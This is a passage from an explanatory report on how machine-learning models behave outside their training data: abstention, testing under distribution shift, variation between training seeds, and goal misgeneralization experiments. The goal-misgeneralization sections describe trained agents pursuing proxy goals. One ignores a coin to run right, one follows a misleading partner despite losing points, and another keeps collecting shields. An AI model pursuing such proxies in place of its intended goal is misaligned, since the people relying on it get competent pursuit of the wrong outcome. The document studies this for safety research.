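The rule can become useless when the family of functions is slightly richer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) discusses functions that are positive on one interval and negative elsewhere. Suppose crates break only if their weight lies within some unknown interval, perhaps because those weights make the conveyor shake. If no training crate broke, the interval could lie between any two neighboring weights in the data. For any weight that doesn't exactly match a training crate's, one function that fits the data predicts a break and another doesn't, so the system must abstain.

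If crates might break at any set of weights, the system must abstain on every weight it hasn't seen, even after it has seen crates break. Large neural networks are flexible enough to fit nearly any such set. The rule can also require a lot of data even without distribution shift. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Kivinen that a learner that may never make a mistake needs exponentially many examples even when the true function is a simple rectangle.

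### Using unlabeled inputs from deployment

Goldwasser and colleagues make abstention practical by allowing a few mistakes and using unlabeled deployment inputs. In the interval example, the warehouse can weigh the new crates before it handles them. The system abstains on crates in any gap between neighboring training weights that contains more than, say, ten new crates, and predicts "survives" for all the others. Since the true interval must fit inside one gap, the system makes at most ten mistakes.

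Their general algorithm first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches for a rival function that agrees with the classifier on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible. The system abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search repeats until no rival disagrees on more than a chosen share ε of the new inputs. This limits the errors because the true function is one of the possible rivals. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the new inputs, the true function would disagree with it on all of those inputs, and the search would not have stopped.

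Suppose the warehouse's classifier sorts crates by their lids. Sorting by label fits all the old crates but gives a different answer from the classifier on 20 percent of the second supplier's crates, so the algorithm abstains on both kinds of crate whose lid and label conflict.

Under Theorem 5.2 of the paper, the amount of data this takes depends on the family's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. With 10,000 labeled training inputs and as many unlabeled deployment inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the system misclassifies at most 26 percent of deployment inputs and abstains on at most 13 percent of inputs like those in training. With a million of each, these bounds fall to about 3 and 1.5 percent. Halving the bounds takes roughly four times as much data, and for some families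 no method can do substantially better.

The theorem does not limit how often the system abstains in deployment, and no useful theorem could. The deployment abstention rate is at most the rate on training inputs plus the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. For the second supplier, this distance is 20 percentage points. If training and deployment have no inputs in common, the distance is 100 points and the system may abstain on everything.

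The guarantee requires the true function to belong to the chosen family and to stay the same in deployment, so it fails if blue crates start to contain paint. If the best function in the family is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, no method can guarantee error and abstention rates much below 10 percent, ignoring constant factors. The system also needs a batch of deployment inputs before it answers, although it can sometimes flag doubtful decisions afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where abstentions would fall mostly on one group, such as people with darker skin in a face classifier. Collecting more varied training data would be better in such cases.

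### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) describes algorithms that take labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, then either return a classifier or reject the deployment distribution as a whole. With high probability, any classifier they return has a deployment error of at most ε, whatever the deployment distribution is. If the deployment inputs follow the training distribution, the algorithms must return a classifier with high probability.

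Under this definition, an algorithm may reject a harmless change. But it can't just check whether the two distributions are the same, because even in simple cases that takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Instead, one method compares the averages of products of features. For example, blue lids and round labels could be coded as +1, and white lids and square labels as −1. If a new supplier sends 40 percent blue and round, 40 percent white and square, and 10 percent of each mixed kind, the average lid and the average label are both still 0. But the average of lid times label falls from 1 to 0.6, which reveals the new combinations. The method works only if simple polynomials closely bound every function in the family from above and below.

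The running time depends heavily on the family of functions. *Halfspaces* compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. If the training inputs follow a standard bell curve, the running time for halfspaces grows only as a power of the number of features, *d*, for any fixed ε. For convex sets, it grows exponentially with *d*, whereas ordinary learning without a shift takes time exponential in roughly the square root of *d*. Some error is unavoidable if no function in the family does well in both training and deployment.

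*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks with any fixed number of layers, under conditions on the training distribution. In both papers, the guarantee covers only the classifier that the algorithm returns, so a company could not use it to certify a language model it had already trained another way.

### Asking for help

When an agent abstains, somebody may still need to decide what happens next. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never observes these chances, but it should become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a shrinking share of cases.

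Theorem 4.1 of the paper shows that this is impossible in general, even if similar situations carry similar risks and the mentor is infallible. Suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 groups, each with its own safe action, and the agent makes a million decisions after asking about only a few of the groups. It will guess wrong about half the time. If each wrong action has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe through half a million of them is about e^(−12.5), or four in a million.

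The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that the agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. It also relies on *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which keeps its mistakes rare. It asks for help whenever it has not seen the mentor choose its intended action in a similar situation, which keeps the harm from each mistake small.

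Theorem 5.2 shows that the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking both fall toward zero, but the bound on the rate of asking can fall extremely slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound after *T* decisions in situations described by *n* features is *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)). It reaches 10 percent after a million decisions with one feature, but only after 10^42 decisions with ten.

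The agent also learns to be only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where one action can permanently change what is possible later. Without help or some other assumption, no guarantee is possible, because one untried action may lead to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero. The time needed for this also grows exponentially with the number of features.

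Both results depend on a distance measure that reflects which situations call for the same action. A room with the parcel at one end and the lamp at the other may look much like the courier robot's training rooms, but a mentor would send the robot somewhere different. Local generalization then holds only with a very large *L*, and the limit on the agent's extra risk grows in proportion to *L*.

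## Evidence from repeating the same training run

Tests of a finished model cover only one of the functions that its training could have produced. A developer can see how different the others might be by training the model again with another random seed, keeping the data, architecture and all other settings the same.

### What a difference between runs establishes

Researchers train many models that differ only in random seed, check that they do equally well on held-out familiar data, and then compare them on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose ten such models have harm rates on the unfamiliar inputs ranging from 2 to 9 percent. Each model fits the data, so the identification region contains all ten rates, and a sharp bound must cover at least the range from 2 to 9 percent.

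Repeating the training run can't rule out behaviors that didn't appear, because training may only rarely produce some of the functions that fit the data. If one warehouse run in a thousand produces a model that follows the label, there is a 99 percent chance that ten runs won't produce one. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call a group of retrained models only a "conservative indicator" of what the training process leaves open.

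A developer learns more from retraining if she only wants to predict the next run of the same process. If *n* independent runs give *n* different harm rates, the next run's rate is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls outside the range seen so far is 2/(*n* + 1), which is 18 percent after ten runs and 0.7 percent after 278.

*Predicting is not Understanding* shows that repeating a training run with different seeds can understate how differently models that fit the same training data can behave outside it. Each image in one experiment was a collage of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four tiles indicated the correct label in training, so a model could rely on any of them, but only one did in each test. Ordinary training learned the digit, the easiest tile, and did no better than guessing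 when the label depended on another tile. Running it with more seeds would have suggested that there was only one way to do the task. The researchers then trained eight models together, with one penalty for responding to the same features and another that kept those features realistic. After some further training, the best of the eight on each test scored 91 percent with house numbers, 81 percent with clothing and 67 percent with vehicles, close to what training directly on each kind of tile could achieve.

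The same pattern appeared in images of tissue samples. When the image features were kept fixed and only the final classifier was retrained, different seeds all gave about 68.4 percent accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital. Classifiers trained to rely on different features scored both above and below that figure, and the best of twelve averaged about 82 percent. Ordinary training might never produce these classifiers, but excluding them from a bound for that reason relies on an assumption about inductive bias.

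The measured spread can also be wider than the true spread, because models with the same true accuracy will get different scores on a small test. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check whether chance could explain the differences. In their study of ten skin-condition classifiers, accuracy varied more between runs for two skin types than it did overall. Chance could easily explain the variation for one skin type but was a less likely explanation for the other.

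A badly trained run also widens the spread between repeated runs, even though it doesn't fit the training data as well as the others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. Two runs scored about 76 percent on a reasoning benchmark, and the third scored 68.7 percent. The third run also left out the requested final line in 41 percent of its answers, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, so it may have learned less. All three runs reasoned in Greek, so the seed affected some behaviors much more than others.

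### Epidemics, photographs and pronouns

D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D* the average number of days a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, and early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a *D* of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a *D* of 2. But the first epidemic peaks with 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 percent. The researchers found that the starting value of *D* determined which forecast their fitting procedure returned.

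Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, were trained separately on the ImageNet photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which would do better on the pixelated ones.

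Models with similar average accuracy can also label individual examples differently. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different labels to 51 percent of the images on average, compared with 25 percent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

In another of their case studies, the seed affected how much language models relied on gender stereotypes. The researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, on general text five times, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 percent accurate. The test sentences mentioned a person's profession and contained enough information to settle the answer without knowing anyone's gender. The researchers measured how much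 each model's tendency to link the pronoun to the profession depended on the pronoun's gender, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, which suggests that some of the differences arose before fine-tuning.

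McCoy, Min and Linzen had already reported a similar result in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs but differed widely on HANS, a test for shortcuts such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their five pretrained models. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 percent, and a model's rank on those pairs was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS (correlation 0.07).

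### Pretraining a model 278 times

In a much larger experiment, Yang and Park (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, November 2026) pretrained the same small transformer with 278 different seeds. The training text described geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. It identified each real city by an arbitrary code and never gave its coordinates, so a model had to infer the map from the relations.

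Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups, so they were outside the support of the fine-tuning data, although the pretraining text had mixed the groups freely. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

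The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5 percent of each other, but accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Yang and Park treat accuracy up to 20.5 percent as a failure to generalize, because models whose pretraining never linked the two groups scored up to 20 percent. By that standard, 216 runs failed, and only 15 reached 30 percent.

Choosing the runs with the lowest pretraining loss would hardly have helped. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the best 15, and a random choice of 27 would have included one or two. Accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was also a poor guide to accuracy on mixed groups. Median accuracy on the familiar kind was 89 percent, and many runs that failed on mixed groups did as well on it as the runs that succeeded. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.51, so accuracy on familiar examples accounted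 for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy on mixed groups.

Because the models' losses could differ by up to 5 percent, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, to within about half a percent. Accuracy on mixed groups still ranged from 8 to 45 percent. The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed, explaining 74 percent of the variation in a random sample of 43 pretrained models.

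A pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. To separate their effects, the researchers combined the initial weights from each of ten runs with the data order from each of the others. Neither the initial weights nor the data order from a successful run reliably gave good results in a new combination.

The reported accuracies are the highest each run reached during fine-tuning. A developer without mixed examples wouldn't know when to stop, and might get lower accuracy. Two of the better models, for instance, had fallen to between 25 and 27 percent by the end of a fine-tuning run.

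### What made some runs better

Yang and Park suspected that the runs differed in their internal representations, the numbers a network computes for each city partway through its calculation. They tested this by changing the representations directly.

The researchers first trained models that received each city's true coordinates as an extra internal signal. Accuracy on mixed groups rose from 17 to 90 percent. When the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 17 percent, so the models needed the correct coordinates and not just a distinctive signal for each city.

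The researchers next trained two models that had failed to imitate the internal representations of one of the best. The imitation continued during fine-tuning, after which the two models scored 28 and 27 percent. For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models to imitate the better model's outputs on the pretraining text instead. They then matched its most likely next character more often than before, but scored only 7 percent on mixed groups. Two models can therefore behave very similarly on familiar text and still generalize differently after the same fine-tuning.

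Copying representations helped even models whose pretraining had never linked the Americas with the rest of the world. Later training on the missing relations did not raise any of 25 runs above the failure threshold, but one model that copied the representations of a model with a joint map scored 32 percent.

These interventions are good evidence that the representations caused much of the difference between runs, but they don't show which property of a representation matters. Simple measures of its geometry barely correlated with success, and copying a good representation recovered only part of the benefit of supplying the true map.

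The researchers found a way to recognize promising models without mixed examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lets a model with a poor map fit the familiar examples by distorting the map. When the researchers penalized changes to the representation, models with poor maps could no longer do this, and accuracy on familiar examples ranged from 10 to 86 percent. When they paired a run that generalized with one that didn't, the run that generalized had the higher familiar accuracy in about 95 percent of pairs. The penalty suits this task because the cities' locations are fixed, but a task that required a new representation might need a different check.

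### Repeated runs of language models

Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using ten pretraining runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the training text also included questions that combined the two facts by asking which country the person lives in. They tested the models on the same question about the other 160 people.

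Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent for the smaller models and from 30 to 54 percent for the larger ones. Copying a better model's representation raised the worst small model's accuracy from 22 to 40 percent, while keeping that model close to its own original representation gave 26 percent. For the larger models, copying from layers near the output beat keeping them close to their own original representations in 22 of 24 settings, but copying from earlier layers added little.

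The replication therefore supports the claim that a pretrained model generalizes well partly because of its representations, and that this part can be transferred. It doesn't show that equally good language models vary as much as the city models did, because it has only ten runs at each size and uses one artificial task. Yang and Park say they don't know whether their findings hold at larger scales.

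Other researchers had already identified two of the ten larger models as outliers. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The exceptions were these two runs, both at the largest size, which had sudden jumps in training loss. Part of the range that Yang and Park found among the larger models may therefore come from runs that trained badly.

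Even where average accuracy was stable, the models often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as when models choose evenly among four answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on 62.5 percent of questions.

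How much models agree also depends on the word they are predicting. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the seeds at each size. Predictions became similar for common words and function words like "the", but for rare words they differed more at the end of training than at the start. Later in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smallest models' hardly did. This is some reason to expect larger models to be more consistent, though the largest tested had only 410 million parameters and the test text came from the same collection as the training text.

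### When familiar accuracy predicts unfamiliar accuracy

If equally accurate models can differ so much on new inputs, it is surprising how well familiar accuracy sometimes predicts accuracy elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy after a distribution shift. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line:

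Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + intercept

Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, which spreads out values near 0 and 100 percent. The line explained more than 99 percent of the variation when models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were tested on newly collected photographs of the same kind. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it to a different point on the same line.

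*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for CIFAR-10.1, another such collection. A model with 95 percent accuracy on familiar images should therefore get about 88 percent on the new ones, and a model with 90 percent accuracy should get about 81 percent.

The regularity is compatible with large differences between seeds. When models range from poor to excellent, a line can explain nearly all the variation in new accuracy and still leave differences between models with the same familiar accuracy. If the transformed new accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5, a line that explains 99 percent of the variation leaves a standard deviation of 0.05 around it, or about 1.4 percentage points for models near 80 percent accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost the same familiar accuracy, so a line could explain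 very little of the difference between them.

For some shifts, models' accuracy on familiar data has no useful linear relationship to their accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a new one. Models with 95 percent accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95 percent at the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten runs did not remove the variation. The relationship was also unreliable for some artificial image corruptions, such as random noise. In a wildlife photography task, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

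*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports several datasets where higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. In such cases, choosing the model with the best accuracy on familiar data will miss the models that do best after the shift.

Fitting Miller and colleagues' line requires correct labels from the new setting, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without those labels. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed with each other on familiar inputs and on new ones. Where the accuracies lay on a line, the agreement rates did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy on new inputs from its accuracy on familiar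 ones. Where the agreement rates lay on a line, the predictions were off by at most 2 percentage points on average.

For a model with 95 percent accuracy on familiar data, the agreement line gives 88.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and the accuracy line gives 87.9 percent. On CIFAR-10.2, a similar collection, the two lines are further apart, at 87.6 and 83.6 percent. On the tumor images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line, so a developer checking agreement would have had a warning not to trust the method. The match between the two lines seems to be specific to neural networks, and Baek and colleagues do not have a full explanation for it.

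*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tests whether perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, tracks accuracy across versions of a model saved during training. Versions with lower perplexity were generally more accurate on familiar data, but this pattern disappeared on unfamiliar data, where the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The paper attributes this to the model's growing confidence. Wrong answers raise perplexity more when the model is confident in them, so perplexity can worsen even if the model makes no more mistakes than before. A developer who uses perplexity to choose a version for unfamiliar data could therefore discard the most accurate one.

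### When the line supports a claim

Suppose a hospital has tested 20 models on its own labeled images, and their accuracies on those images lie close to a line when plotted against their accuracies on familiar data. The hospital can reasonably use the line to predict how accurate another model of the same kind will be on its images, if that model's accuracy on familiar data falls within the range of the other 20. The new model may still lie off the line, and the hospital could test it directly on the same images.

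If the hospital has only unlabeled images, it can check whether agreement rates lie on a line, but it must assume that accuracy follows the same line. Agreement rates can't show whether the correct answers themselves have changed, as they do when paint arrives in the warehouse's blue crates.

Without data from the new setting, a developer can only assume that the next shift will resemble earlier ones in which a linear relationship held. That assumption is an untested extrapolation, much like assuming that the breakage rate follows a straight line beyond 15 kilos. It is also an extrapolation to apply the line to a model that is more accurate than any used to fit it, or that had a different kind of pretraining.

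An accurate prediction of average accuracy may also not answer the developer's main question. If a line correctly predicts 88 percent accuracy, the other 12 percent of outputs are wrong, and any share of those errors could be harmful.

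## Evidence from agents trained on ambiguous goals

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish an agent that blunders from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. To study the second kind of failure, researchers train agents in simple games and mazes where two goals earn the same reward, like the courier robot's parcel and lamp. They then test the agents with the two goals separated.

### A coin at the end of the level

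*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of this kind. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. At least three goals fit this training: reach the coin, keep moving right, or reach the wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. Training had included no such levels, so the no-assumption bound on how often the agent would collect the coin in them ran from 0 to 100 percent.

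Across several seeds, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins collected can hide that it is pursuing the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. If we assume the agent competently pursues either the coin or the right-hand end, and use the baseline as the rate of accidental hits, the share should lie between roughly 55 and 100 percent, and the trained agent was near the bottom of that range.

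Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall to test whether it had learned to move right or to reach the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The agent's network also included a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chose actions had learned different proxies, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

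When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin much less often in new levels, and larger percentages reduced misses further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to reach coins anywhere in a level. Levels with coins further left were still outside the training support, so the no-assumption bound for them hadn't changed. The agents improved on those levels because inductive bias, in this case, favored the intended goal once "go to the end" no longer fit the training levels.

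Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" both fit the training, so the training left open how often the agent would choose each object. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

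### Shields, spheres and sums

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in more varied settings. The table describes three of them.

| What training covered | Two goals that fit | New situation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-step games of collecting apples, with monsters nearly always around | Collect shields while monsters remain; always favor shields over apples | 200-step games, in which the agent often destroys all the monsters | It kept collecting shields and got fewer apples |
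| Visiting colored spheres alongside a partner that knows the right order | Visit the spheres in the right order; follow the partner | A partner that takes a wrong order | It followed the partner |
| Ten written examples of sums with two unknown variables | Ask for missing values; ask at least one question before answering | Sums with no unknown variables | It asked questions like "What's 6?" |

The no-assumption bound allowed any behavior in each of these new situations. A list of the goals that fit the examples would have helped most with the sums, which were given to Gopher, an early language model. Gopher's examples had only sums with two unknown variables. Both goals call for the same questions when a sum has one or three unknowns, and Gopher handled those sums correctly.

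The agent collected more shields than one trained on 200-step games, but fewer than an agent that always favored shields would have. Its behavior fit a goal between the two in the table, so an observer who concluded from such a list that it must have one or the other would have been wrong. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

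The agent with the misleading partner did far worse than one that moved at random. It kept following its partner even though it lost points for each wrong sphere and its input included its recent rewards. An incompetent agent would have done less damage. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck. The failure with the misleading partner is also better evidence about ordinary training than the other two, because the researchers found it in an existing agent that nobody had designed to show it.

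An agent can also leave its training support through its own actions. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it chopped so badly that trees were always plentiful, and chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became skilled, it cleared almost all the trees and earned very few points for a long time before learning to chop less. In versions where a cleared forest never grew back, it could not recover.

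### Why a proxy can survive counterexamples

An agent that pursues a proxy goal does not get the best possible score if the proxy and the intended goal lead to different scores in even a few training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training may still produce such an agent, because real training stops somewhat short of the best score.

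Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and let ε be the training tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average score training may stop. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so

average training loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

If α is no larger than ε, this agent is within the tolerance. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, and the agent loses more than *C* on each by pursuing the proxy. Its average loss is then more than β × *C*.

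For example, the courier's parcel and lamp might be apart in one training room in a thousand. A robot that goes to the lamp loses one point in each such room, or 0.001 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 points of the best average score could produce it. In a building where the two are apart in 90 percent of rooms, the robot would lose 0.9 points on average. If it lost only 0.1 points in each room where the two are apart, training could produce it even if such rooms made up 10 percent of training.

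The theorem extends the earlier point about thin coverage from single mistakes to whole goals. Friedl and colleagues' lemma required an exact tie between the goals in training, but this theorem requires only a near tie. Training still may return the wrong agent but need not, because the same tolerance also admits an agent that pursues the parcel.

### Training against the worst regret

An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable score there minus the agent's expected score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize their largest regret across all levels, which is Manski's minimax-regret criterion.

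An ideal agent that can see the whole level could have zero regret on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Training that comes within ε of this minimum must therefore produce an agent with regret of at most ε on every level. The lamp-seeking robot has a regret of 1 wherever the parcel and the lamp are apart. If ε is 0.01, such training can't produce this robot even if the two are apart in only one room in a billion, because the maximum regret doesn't depend on how often a room occurs. In deployment, the agent's average regret is at most ε on any mix of the levels considered, because an average can't exceed the maximum.

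Maximizing the worst *score* would not work as well, because the worst levels may be impossible. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse in a maze, every agent scores 0 and has nothing to learn. When the researchers tried this criterion in one maze task, about 80 percent of the selected levels were impossible under most of the training mixes. An impossible level has zero regret, so a search for high regret does not select it.

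The method assumes that the developer can train the agent on the distinguishing levels once she has found them, and that the reward is correct there. She doesn't have to know the proxy in advance. But a fallible judge, like the engineer who misses subtle bugs, may give the wrong reward in those levels.

### Three mazes, and where the method fell short

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of maze, each with a mouse as the agent.

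- In the first, training levels nearly always had the cheese in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was a proxy for "go to the cheese".
- In the second, the cheese nearly always lay on a dish, and the proxy was the dish.
- In the third, the mouse earned points by opening chests with keys. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, which made it a waste of time.

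The agents were trained on sets in which zero to 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing levels, or 100 percent for comparison, and then tested on distinguishing levels. When the share was zero, the training data put no limit on how the agents would score in the test. When the share was small but positive, a perfect optimizer would have to learn the intended goal, but an imperfect one could still learn either goal.

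Ordinary training picked levels at random. In the corner and key mazes, agents trained this way pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The agents that pursued the proxy did well on the usual levels and scored highly by the proxy on the distinguishing ones, so incompetence does not explain their behavior. Longer training helped a little, as the theorem suggests if more training reduces ε. In the dish maze, with one distinguishing level in a thousand, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

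The regret-based methods kept and trained on a collection of 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret was highest. One method could only reuse levels from random sampling, while another, ACCEL, also made edited copies of them. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1 percent of the sampled levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best score for each level, ACCEL performed well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

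A developer will rarely know the best possible score on a level. The practical versions instead used the highest score the agent had reached there, which can be much too low. In the key maze, agents seldom did well by luck on levels with few chests, so their regret on those levels looked small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

The methods also had trouble with very rare levels, because they can't train on a level until they have sampled or built it. ACCEL succeeded without distinguishing levels to sample only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. When the researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze, some agents that did well overall failed at particular positions. The theorem assumes a perfect search for the worst level, which these methods did not achieve.

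### Predicting preferences from training history

In all these experiments, the researchers started with a proxy in mind. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, instead asked whether they could predict an agent's preferences among many objects from its training goals.

The agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. Three colors and four shapes gave twelve possible objects. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 more trained on one object and then on a second. These 108 agents make up the main analysis. Another 190 agents had an additional, worthless object in the maze during at least one stage of training, bringing the total to 298.

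Each test maze contained two objects chosen from a set of 24, which included a new color and two new shapes. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. An agent trained on a red cross alone could have learned to seek red things, crosses, or any object at all. It had never had to choose between two objects, so its training was compatible with any choice in the test.

The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and assumed that a larger difference in scores means a more reliable preference. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near ties. An observer who has seen many of an agent's choices outside its training support can therefore predict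 most of the others.

The preferences also depended systematically on training. Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross was the most influential feature. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, which was also the color of the walls, had the least influence.

Agents kept preferences from early training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue things and diamonds, though neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red highly and crosses only weakly. When goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could greatly change the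 final preferences.

### A small model of how goals form

To predict such preferences without testing the agent, Brown and Young built a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape. If objects A and B have values *a* and *b*, the agent reaches A first with probability e^*a* / (1 + e^*a* + e^*b*), where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Simulated training on one object, with no other in the maze, raises its value toward a target and changes the value of every other object according to how similar it is:

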